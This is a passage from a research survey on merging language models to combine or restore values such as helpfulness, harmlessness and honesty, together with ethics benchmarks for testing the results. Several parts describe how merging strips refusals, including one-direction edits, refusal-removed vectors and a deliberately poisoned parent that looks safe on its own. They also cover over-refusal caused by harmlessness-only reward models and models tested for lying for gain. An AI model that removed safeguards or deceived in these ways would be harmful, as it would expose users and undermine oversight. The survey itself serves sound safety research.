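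These tests measure only part of what the three words usually mean. The honesty score was the share of 500 answers that GPT-4 judged free of made-up information. RESM's lead over the best mixture on Llama amounts to 13 of those answers. The helpfulness tests mostly covered mathematics, science questions and programming. None of the tests gave the model a reason to lie, or checked which value it would put first when two conflicted.

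### Removing disagreement from the training examples

Conflict between values can begin in the training data. If a user asks how to pick a lock, detailed instructions may be more helpful, while a refusal may be more harmless. Training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness would then push the weights in opposite directions.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, remove such examples before training. For each pair of answers, reward models measure how much better the preferred answer is on each of *n* values. The team puts these gaps on a common scale, and if they are g₁ to gₙ, the consistency of the pair is

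$$VC = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{g_1^2 + \dots + g_n^2}}$$

Consistency is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list in which all the gaps are equal. If the preferred answer is better by 2 on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness, the consistency is 0.95. If it is instead worse by 1 on harmlessness, the consistency drops to 0.32. With two values, a threshold of about 0.7 keeps only pairs in which the preferred answer is better on both.

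The team trained one Llama 2 model per value on the remaining pairs and merged the models by a weighted average. The table gives reward-model scores for three values. The scores have no natural unit, and higher is better.

| | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 | −6.53 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 | −14.39 |
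| Trained for honesty | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 |
| Plain merge | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| Joint training on all three | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

The plain merge was less harmless than the base model, even though one of the models in it was trained for harmlessness. VC-Soup improved on the base model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and had the highest average score. However, joint training produced a more harmless model than VC-Soup did, and the average depends heavily on honesty, where the scores vary most.

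Much of the improvement came from filtering the training data. In a test of two values, a plain merge scored 1.62 for helpfulness and −0.01 for harmlessness. A single model trained on filtered helpfulness data scored higher on both, at 2.10 and 0.12. Merging it with the model trained on filtered harmlessness data raised the scores to 2.20 and 0.57.

The filter discards the conflict cases, the only pairs that show what to do when being helpful would cause harm, and these scores do not measure that loss. Like Ji's base model, which saw no conflict cases, a model trained on filtered pairs learns what good answers have in common, but not which value to prioritize when they conflict. Xu and colleagues report a sign of this. As the threshold rises, the frontier improves but gets shorter, so the merging coefficient offers a narrower choice between the values.

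### Making the value vectors independent

An earlier method from the same group, MVA, keeps the conflicting examples and changes the training instead. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, train the models in sequence and penalise statistical dependence between each new task vector and the earlier ones, so that adding one value should disturb the others less. MVA also lets each coefficient lie anywhere between 0 and 1 without requiring them to add up to 1, so a merge can include both value vectors at full strength instead of half of each.

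The table shows how much each change contributed, again in reward-model scores for Llama 2.

| | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Merge with neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Wider range of coefficients only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independent vectors only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from making the vectors independent. This requires control over the parent models' training, because whoever trains each new vector has to account for the previous ones. Nobody could use this method to add honesty from a model that someone else had already trained.

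MVA and VC-Soup also suggest different explanations of interference. MVA makes the value vectors less similar, while VC-Soup makes them more similar, and both did better than a plain merge. Similarity therefore can't be good or bad in itself. Two vectors may be alike because both contain what makes an answer good by any standard, or they may overlap where the values need different changes.

### Conflict inside the models

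In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how values are related inside four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They looked for attention heads whose activity distinguished good answers from bad ones on a particular value. For each head, they subtracted the average activity on bad answers from the average on good answers to get a direction for that value. Where two values shared a head, they measured the angle between the two directions. The directions partly agree if the angle is below 90° and partly oppose each other if it is above 90°.

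| | Average angle in the four models |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 64–72° |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 79–84° |
| Harmlessness and honesty | 87–94° |

Helpfulness and harmlessness had the most similar directions, although they are the pair most often described as conflicting. This may be because the preferred answers in both datasets were also better written. The directions for harmlessness and honesty were close to independent on average, but they opposed each other in some heads.

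The angles describe activity in selected heads, not weight changes, so they do not predict how well a merge will work. An average angle can also hide the cases that matter, because two values may call for similar answers to most requests but very different answers to requests for dangerous information.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found a clearer conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. On average, the mixed models correctly judged 57% of the helpfulness test cases and 62% of the harmlessness test cases that at least one single-value model had judged correctly. They retained simple behaviour well, such as preferring to refuse offensive requests (87%), but retained only about 24% on some tests designed to catch answers that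 look helpful but do not follow the instructions.

The standard is demanding, since two models between them will get more cases right than either does alone. But Tanwar and Atanasova also found a likely mechanism. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness. Replacing the activity of these shared neurons in a mixed model with activity from the helpful model shifted its judgments in one direction, and using activity from the harmless model shifted them in the opposite direction. The mixed models were trained jointly, not merged, so avoiding merging would not remove the conflict.

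The study also suggests that over-refusal comes from reward models trained only for harmlessness. These models scored the refusal higher in 98.7% of the cases where refusing was right, but scored the answer higher in only 5.8% of the cases where answering was right. A language model trained to maximize these scores would learn to refuse almost anything that looked risky.

### Can a coefficient express a moral priority?

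Suppose someone values helpfulness and honesty equally and therefore merges two models in equal shares. This gives the intended balance only if both values are equally sensitive to changes in the weights. To see why, take a model with one weight θ, which is 0 in the helpful parent and 1 in the honest parent. Let helpfulness be −θ² and honesty be −k(θ − 1)², so that each value declines as the weight moves away from its own parent, and honesty declines k times as fast. If honesty has a moral weight of μ and helpfulness has 1 − μ, the best share for the honest parent is

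$$\lambda = \frac{\mu k}{1-\mu+\mu k}$$

With k = 1, the coefficient λ equals the moral weight. With k = 4 and equal moral weights, λ is 2/2.5 = 0.8, so an equal merge would give honesty too little influence. Rame and colleagues prove that if every merge is on the Pareto frontier, each weighted sum of the rewards has a coefficient that is best for it, but they do not prove that this coefficient equals the moral weight. Setting the two equal worked acceptably in their captioning experiment, though they also recommend checking other values on separate examples. RESM's coefficients reflect people's preferences even less, because it sets each parent's share according to how much that parent's parameters changed.

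A more basic problem is that a weighted sum always lets a large enough gain in one value make up for a loss in another. Even if honesty counts ten times as much as helpfulness, a large enough gain in helpfulness justifies a lie. Some ethical views reject this and hold that one duty always comes first, and that other considerations matter only among the options that satisfy it. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

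A weighted sum can imitate lexical priority as long as the stakes are limited. If no workshop can help more than 30 people, a promise weight of 30 ensures that the group never breaks a promise to help more people. An equal merge with a parent that ignores promises lowers the weight to 15, so the merged model breaks a promise once doing so would help 16 more people. The absolute duty to keep promises has become a strong preference, but a test that used only smaller differences in the number of people helped would not detect the change.

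One reply from defenders of merging is that many ethical views allow trade-offs. Guarini's contributory standards, which can be outweighed, are much closer to a weighted sum than to a strict ranking. Someone who thinks of promises this way would not see it as a defect that sufficiently strong considerations can outweigh a promise in a merged model.

Another reply is that a developer can make many merges and apply the priority when choosing among them, rather than through the coefficient. The rule for choosing can put harmlessness first. If it requires a harmlessness score of at least 6, only the equal merge and the harmless parent remain from the four models above, and the merge is the more helpful of the two. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it applies the priority to average scores, while a duty that always comes first has to hold in each case. A merge that gives safe replies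 98% of the time may pass the requirement and still put helpfulness first in the other 2%.

Defenders of merging can point out that mixing data involves trade-offs too. The proportion of honesty examples in a training set is no closer to a moral principle than a merging coefficient is, and changing it requires retraining. Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the balance after training is more transparent because engineers don't have to fix it in advance. This is a good argument for merging over mixing, but it does not show that either method can produce an absolute duty.

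### Combining verdicts instead of weights

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty similarly ask how to act when several ethical theories seem plausible but give different advice. Their proposals usually combine the theories' verdicts. A developer could do the same with an ensemble by training one model to judge cases by duties, another by benefits and perhaps a third by fairness, then combining their verdicts while keeping the models separate.

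The simplest rule is a majority vote. It needs no common scale, so a model that scores its options more strongly gains no extra influence. But voting can produce inconsistent priorities. Suppose the group can run only one of three workshops, A, B or C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty model | A | B | C |
| Benefit model | B | C | A |
| Fairness model | C | A | B |

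If A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A, the result depends on which pair the models vote on first. Adding up the models' scores avoids this cycle but requires a common scale. It also requires deciding again how much each value counts against the others, which is the main difficulty of merging.

A veto can express lexical priority exactly. The duty model first rules out every option that breaks a formal pledge, however many people it would help, and the benefit model then chooses whichever remaining option helps the most people. A supervisor can still see where the models disagree and which model rejected which option. The models do not need to share a base model.

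Despite these advantages, the developer has to run several models on every question and decide what happens when the duty model rules out every option. Verdicts are easy to combine when the choice is between two workshops, but much harder to combine when the output is a long conversation. A veto also lets one model's mistakes override the other models' verdicts. If the model with the veto judged requests as the harmlessness-only reward models of Tanwar and Atanasova did, the system would refuse most of the harmless requests that look dangerous.

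Combining the models' verdicts does not transfer a disposition either, because the benefit model is unchanged and would break pledges again if the duty model were switched off. A developer could distil the combined verdicts into a single model, but it might keep every pledge in training and still break one when the stakes were higher.

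## How merging weakens or restores a model's refusal of harmful requests

Most research on transferring values between models by merging is about the refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is easy to test, since a researcher can send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a classifier label the answers. Suitable parent models are also easy to find, because companies publish both base models, which seldom refuse, and the assistants they make from them. Developers also need ways to restore refusal, because fine-tuning an assistant on harmless material, such as medical conversations, can make it refuse less.

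Refusal may also be unusually easy to change. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, found that a change along a single direction in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 20% to 64%. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point. A behaviour that depends on so little of the network should be easy to add or remove, but there is no reason to expect the same of honesty or promise-keeping.

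Refusal is only a small part of ethics. A model can decline to explain how to poison someone and still enter a false waiting time for Dana's hospital. The requests in these tests are usually recognisable as harmful, and nothing rewards the model for complying, so the tests show little about how it prioritises conflicting considerations. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) define safety alignment as giving responses that are safe, ethical and consistent with human values, but they measured the percentage of answers that a classifier labelled safe.

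### Inheriting unsafe behaviour

Hammoud and colleagues merged general assistants with specialist models that refused less often, then tested the merged models on 1,733 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for merges made with TIES, a method that resolves sign conflicts between task vectors.

| | Mistral and MAmmoTH (science) | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM (biology) | Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH |
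|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, in that order | 91.5, 64.8 | 97.9, 48.3 | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 |
| Settings found by trying many combinations | 72.7 | 89.3 | 76.5 |
| Automatic search, specialist questions only | 61.6 | 79.8 | 49.1 |
| Automatic search, specialist questions and refusals | 78.1 | 96.0 | 76.6 |

The last row shows their remedy, which treats refusal as another skill to preserve in the merge. A model without refusal training writes harmful questions, the parents answer them, and a classifier picks out the refusals. The parents also write and answer questions in their specialist fields. An evolutionary search then tries many merging coefficients and keeps those that best reproduce both the refusals and the specialist answers. The merged models were at least as accurate in their specialist fields as those from the search that ignored refusals.

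Much of the damage in the third row therefore came from choosing coefficients for specialist skill alone. In the three-parent merge, adding refusals to the search raised the score by 27.5 points, which only matched ordinary trial and error. With DARE added to TIES, searching with refusals included beat trial and error by 8 points. None of these merges was as safe as its safest parent.

Later papers disagree about whether the effect requires an unsafe parent. In the experiments by Hammoud and colleagues, every set of parents included one that gave unsafe answers to at least 35% of the requests, and the paper attributes its finding to including a misaligned model. The experiments therefore don't support the statement in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) that Hammoud and colleagues found highly misaligned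 merges even when each parent was safe. But inheritance from an unsafe parent can't be the whole explanation, because the three-parent merge that scored 49.1 was less safe than its least safe parent, which scored 65.0.

Ma and colleagues varied the parents more systematically, making 120 merges from three assistants. To each assistant they added a task vector from either mathematics training or a model whose refusals had been removed, using four merging methods and five coefficients. They sent each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

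| | Harmful answers before merging | With the mathematics vector | With the refusal-removed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% (both vectors) | 51–65% (both vectors) |

The four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so the choice of parent, assistant and coefficient mattered much more than the choice of method. The apparent improvement from the mathematics vector came largely from how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, this harmless vector made refusals rarer, and a vector from ordinary instruction-following examples raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 20% to 28%. Merging can therefore weaken refusal somewhat without an ill-behaved parent. But Mistral answered nearly half of the harmful requests before any merge,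 so its result doesn't show that safe parents can produce an unsafe model.

Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its parents shows. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that someone could also cause this deliberately, by contributing a parent that looks safe when tested alone but makes the merged model unsafe. Developers therefore need to test the merged model as well as its parents.

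### Adding an alignment vector

If merging can carry the absence of refusal into a model, it may also be able to carry refusal into one that lacks it. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tried this with a method they call MergeAlign. They took a medical model and a financial model, both descended from the Llama-3-8B base model, and Meta's assistant from the same base. They call the assistant's task vector the alignment vector, τₐ, and the specialist's the domain vector, τ_d. MergeAlign adds both to the base weights θ₀ at full strength:

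$$\theta = \theta_0 + \tau_d + \tau_a$$

The team measured safety with 3,021 prompts from one collection, BeaverTails, and 659 from another, written by people trying to provoke harmful answers.

| | Medical accuracy | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Safe answers, provocation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6% | 70.9% | 22.6% |
| Meta's assistant | 58.1% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Medical model | 61.4% | 67.8% | 29.7% |
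| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the medical model began to list methods, while the merged model advised against it because people could fall. The merged financial model reached the same level of safety, with its BeaverTails score rising from 79.7% to 99.7%, and its average accuracy in finance fell by only 0.4 points. Accuracy changed more on some individual tests, falling from 74.4% to 67.6% on questions about financial reports and rising from 65.6% to 74.3% on another test.

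This is the clearest success in transferring refusal to a model that mostly lacked it. Further training on preferences about safe and unsafe answers did less well, reaching at most 89.6% on BeaverTails with some loss of medical accuracy. But the comparison is uneven, because that training used a few thousand examples, while the alignment vector reflected all of Meta's work on its assistant.

MergeAlign also worked on a programming model, but it made a mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to weight changes. Randomly deleting half of the changes before merging, as DARE does, helped only slightly.

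### Merging a model with its earlier version

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant can merge the result with the original assistant, which already refuses harmful requests reliably. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of the two versions in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. This method needs no safety examples and no other model.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors, then tested it on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HEx-PHI (330 requests). A medical score measures how closely the model's answers resemble doctors' answers.

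| | Medical score | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.524 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Plain average of the two | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Merge with DARE | 0.576 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| Merge along an arc (SLERP) | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |

All three merges kept the medical training, but only the plain average restored most of the refusals on both tests. The other two may be less safe because they contain more of the fine-tuned model, not because of the merging method. Farn and colleagues chose the fine-tuned model's share separately for each method, based on medical performance rather than safety. Ma and colleagues found little difference between methods that used the same coefficient.

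Merging helped less where fine-tuning had done little harm. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 9.1% of HEx-PHI requests before medical training, 12.4% after it and 11.1% after merging. When Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to use software tools, its rate of harmful answers fell to 8.1%, and merging raised it to 9.4%.

### Merging only the layers that have drifted

Averaging every layer also weakens the new training in layers where it has done no damage. SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tries to identify the layers that need repair and leave the rest alone. It works in four steps:

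1. Fine-tune one copy of the assistant on the new task and another on harmful requests paired with safe replies. For each layer, this gives a task change and a safety change.
2. Subtract the base model's weights from the assistant's in each layer. The difference V shows the directions in which the assistant's original training moved the weights.
3. Project the task change onto those directions and measure the cosine between the change and its projection.
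4. If the cosine is below a threshold, typically about 0.7, replace the task change with a mixture of the task change and the safety change. Otherwise leave the layer as it is.

In symbols, with ΔW_f for the task change and ΔW_s for the safety change, the last two steps are

$$\rho = \cos\big(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f\big), \quad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert}, \qquad \Delta W = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s \;\text{ if } \rho < \text{threshold}$$

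Suppose a layer has only two weights and the assistant's training moved only the first. A task change of (4, 3) projects to (4, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.8, so the layer stays as it is. A task change of (3, 4) projects to (3, 0) with a cosine of 0.6, so the layer needs repair. If the safety change is (2, 0) and α is 0.7, the layer's new change is 0.7 × (3, 4) + 0.3 × (2, 0) = (2.7, 2.8).

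The check does not reliably catch changes that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as doing so. If the assistant's training raised the first weight, a task change of (−4, 3) partly undoes that increase, but the cosine is again 0.8 and the layer passes. The check is better at detecting changes unrelated to the assistant's training than changes that reverse it.

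It nevertheless worked well on the accidental drift for which they designed it. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on school mathematics problems.

| | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the training | 77.4% | 12.5% |
| Merge of all layers with the assistant | 77.1% | 13.5% |
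| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% |

SafeMERGE produced a safer model than the original assistant, which merging with the assistant alone would not be expected to do. The extra safety probably came from the copy trained on safe replies. The comparison with merging all the layers therefore partly measures the effect of those replies, which only SafeMERGE used. SafeMERGE was also not always safer than merging all the layers. With Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical questions, both methods produced models that gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time, though SafeMERGE's model was more accurate on the medical questions (72.2% against 64.5%).

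### Penalising changes that affect safety

AlignMerge, from Roy and colleagues, builds the protection into the calculation of the merged weights, which are chosen to minimise the sum of three penalties. The first grows with the distance from the specialist parents, so that the merge keeps their skills. The second grows with movement in directions to which the assistant's safe behaviour is sensitive. It uses the same measure of importance as Fisher merging, but calculated on safety examples. The third applies only when an alignment score falls below a set minimum. If the assistant scores 0.90 and the minimum is 95% of that, or 0.855, the third penalty applies to a merge that scores 0.84 but not to one that scores 0.87.

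The alignment score measures how cleanly a model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. AlignMerge had the highest score of all the merges, but this is weak evidence of safety because the method optimises that very score. The rate of toxic answers is a better test. For Llama-3 8B, the rates were:

| | Toxic answers |
|---|---|
| Safety-trained parent | 6.1% |
| Two specialist parents | 25.8% and 24.1% |
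| Plain average | 22.7% |
| TIES | 17.6% |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% |
| AlignMerge without the penalty on sensitive directions | 14.7% |
| AlignMerge without the minimum score | 13.9% |

The merged model's reasoning score was 79.6, between the specialists' 79.1 and 80.3. Roy and colleagues also report lower toxicity for AlignMerge than for SafeMERGE (11.8%) and MergeAlign (10.5%). However, they credit MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as fitting coefficients to safety examples, which is a different method from the published MergeAlign. They describe SafeMERGE as replacing whole layers, while the original mixes them, so it is unclear whether AlignMerge beat the published methods or other versions of them.

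### Averaging an assistant with its base model

All these repairs bring a model closer to one that refuses. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) moved assistants the other way, towards their base models, to improve calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Training a base model into an assistant tends to make it overconfident. On one set of difficult science questions, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

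The table shows merges of Gemma-3-12B. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and a higher toxicity-test score means safer behaviour.

| Assistant's share | Knowledge accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Toxicity test | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
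| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 100% (assistant) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

The equal merge was more accurate than either parent and had half the assistant's calibration error. Reporting confidence accurately is part of honesty, so the merge improved one ethically relevant behaviour. But it lost the assistant's entire advantage on the toxicity test. Even a merge with a 10% share of the base model lost 28 points on that test. It still followed instructions almost as well as the assistant, so a test of ordinary usefulness would have missed the loss.

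Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that merging does not release dangerous capabilities. This is limited reassurance, because the assistant already had about as much of this knowledge as the base model before merging. Its refusal to share that knowledge protects the public, and neither test measured refusal directly.

They also argue that a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, because the base model scored 60.3 on the toxicity test and every merge scored slightly lower. Even if the argument were right, people who use a merged assistant may expect an assistant's safeguards rather than a base model's.

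### Why some merges keep refusal and others lose it

The studies seem to contradict each other, but a short calculation accounts for much of the difference. Write an assistant as θ₀ + τₐ, the base model plus the alignment vector. Hammoud and colleagues used the assistant as their starting point and treated the specialist's difference from the assistant as its task vector. If the specialist never had the assistant's safety training, its weights are θ₀ + τ_d, and adding the difference with coefficient λ gives

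$$(\theta_0+\tau_a) + \lambda(\tau_d-\tau_a) = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau_d + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_a$$

The more of the specialist the merge includes, the less safety training remains. The same calculation for the other plain merges gives:

| Merge | Safety training kept | Specialist training kept |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a specialist that lacks safety training | 1 − λ | λ |
| MergeAlign | 1 | 1 |
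| Assistant with its own fine-tuned version | 1 | λ |
| Assistant with its base model | λ | none to keep |

Thakkar and colleagues kept the whole alignment vector. Farn and colleagues also kept it, and their merges reduced only the effect of the later training that had weakened refusals. Hu and colleagues reduced the alignment vector itself. The calculation does not explain every result. TIES does more than add vectors, and the calculation does not predict that a three-parent merge would be less safe than all its parents or that MergeAlign would fail on a mathematics model.

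A merged model's safety also depends on how researchers choose the merging coefficients. Hammoud and colleagues' merges lost the most safety when the search optimized for specialist skill alone. Farn and colleagues also chose by skill, and the merge they selected sometimes answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests. In both cases, a search that also measured refusal could have found a safer merge with nearly the same skill.

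Safety scores are hard to compare because they depend on the prompts and on the classifier that judges the answers. Thakkar and colleagues' base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, gave safe answers to 71% of BeaverTails prompts but to only 23% of the provocation prompts. A model can therefore score 70% on BeaverTails with almost no safeguards. Thakkar and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both used the classifier Llama Guard 3 for their main results. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it gave harmful-answer rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher than another classifier did for the same answers. On a sample of 100 answers, the other classifier's judgments matched people's more closely.

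The main results of the four repair studies also leave out over-refusal. A merged model that gives safe answers 99.7% of the time may have acquired the assistant's judgment about which requests are harmful, or it may also refuse legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Farn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier labels answers only as harmful or safe, and does not measure how severe the harm is or whether a refusal was appropriate.

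## How to test whether a merged model has the intended ethics

A transfer experiment needs test cases in which the disposition affects the model's behavior, and other models to compare the merged model with. Researchers have built many ethics tests for language models, and a developer could use most of them on a merged model, but they differ in how much they reveal about a disposition.

### Judgements with a reference answer

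The most common kind of test compares a model's verdicts with people's. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In one example, someone gives an excuse for not walking another person's dog, and the model must judge whether the excuse is reasonable. The model should accept the excuse that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk their dog.

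The best model of 2020 averaged 71% on ETHICS after fine-tuning on its training examples. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that GPT-5 scored 67.4% on 400 ETHICS items and 98.8% on 400 items from Moral Stories, another test with two possible answers. The 2020 models were fine-tuned for ETHICS and scored under different rules, so GPT-5's lower score does not show that models have got worse at it. Label balance also matters. In the 2026 sample, 88.3% of the virtue items had the same answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all three models tested on those items.

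An earlier system, Delphi, was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It gave the expected judgement on 92.8% of new examples from the same collection as its training examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Delphi still gave contradictory judgements in other cases.

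These tests can detect damage to a merged model's moral knowledge and to its judgement in simple cases. They are of little use for testing its priorities, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas.

### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents MoralChoice, a set of 687 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous case, your best friend at work has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's contributions, and you can tell the colleague or keep quiet. Because these cases have no reference answer, the team estimated how likely a model was to choose each action, using three styles of question with the options in both orders.

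Most of the 28 models, all from 2023 or earlier, were uncertain in the ambiguous cases. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and largely agreed with one another. The results are dated, but the method is useful for testing merged models because it measures the probability of each choice, which can reveal a parent model's influence before the merged model's choice changes.

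A single question may also miss a priority that gives way under pressure. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps, and the model sees its earlier choices at each new step. In one illustration, someone desperate for money finds a wallet. A stranger then claims it but seems unfamiliar with it, and finally pulls out a knife. Across nine models, the values a model favoured at the first step were mostly the ones it favoured at the last, but the strength of the preference changed. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18.

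The main example in Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't support their further conclusion that the models' preferences are non-transitive, meaning that no ranking of values fits them. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% and care over fairness 52%. All three preferences fit a ranking of care first, then sanctity, then fairness, although the preference for care over fairness is weaker than one would expect given the other two.

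### Consistency

It would be a real failure of transitivity if, as in an example from Wasson and colleagues, a model choosing between military targets judged that distressing onlookers is worse than damaging an ally's tanks, that damaging the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than distressing onlookers. The team tested five models on 12 sets of choices each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the options could be ranked so that the model's choices matched the ranking at least half the time for every pair. Only eight sets passed at a threshold of 90%, six of them from GPT-5.2.

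Transitivity is a useful check on a merged model. If each parent scores every option and picks the highest, averaging their scores also produces a ranking. So if both parents choose consistently but the merged model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the parents' weight changes have probably interfered with each other.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 models for stable preferences with 161 rounds of choices on questions such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two, so a few of these now old models probably had some stable preferences, while most showed no clear sign of any.

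Another test is to look for contradictions between a model's answers about the same situation. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her husband. He died five years ago, but her child says he is at the grocery store. The researchers wrote three prompts about this scenario from each of three ethical viewpoints, turned the answers into logical statements and looked for conflicts. With duty-based prompts, 25% of the pairs of answers conflicted across four scenarios, and 78% conflicted in the dementia scenario.

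The 78% figure is seven pairs out of nine, from three fairly small open models. The prompts also weren't equivalent, since one asked whether lying was right given a duty to tell the truth, and another asked whether telling the truth was right given a duty to protect her. A model could answer these questions differently without being inconsistent. A consistency test for a merged model should vary only details that make no moral difference.

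### Reasons and conduct

A model can also give acceptable verdicts for bad reasons, or by imitating moral language in its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). One way to investigate it is to ask the model for its reasons. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a case in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save, for example, a boy or an elderly man. An AI judge sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable.

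Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they explained a decision afterward. The reasons they gave beforehand also predicted their choices better. Testers should therefore ask a merged model for its reasons before it decides, though even these may not be what produced the choice.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) note in *Discerning What Matters* that in many tests, the model is given the morally relevant facts. They also test whether a model can find those facts itself and notice when it needs more information. MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas, similarly checks a model's answer against a list of points that philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 to 72 out of 100 on a sample of 100 cases. But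 when these models were asked to write the lists themselves, their lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54, and its lists covered 86%. A model can evidently know about considerations that it leaves out of its answers, so a merge that makes answers shorter could lower its score without changing its ethics.

Tests of conduct have the model act in a game or simulated job that rewards the wrong action. Examples are the hospital office in which Dana must enter the true waiting time and the payoff game in which Lulla and colleagues' models could lie for their own gain. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that even simulations of moral pressure record whether the output is acceptable, not whether moral considerations produced it. These tests are still the most direct evidence of a disposition, because a model that only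 describes honesty well will fail them.

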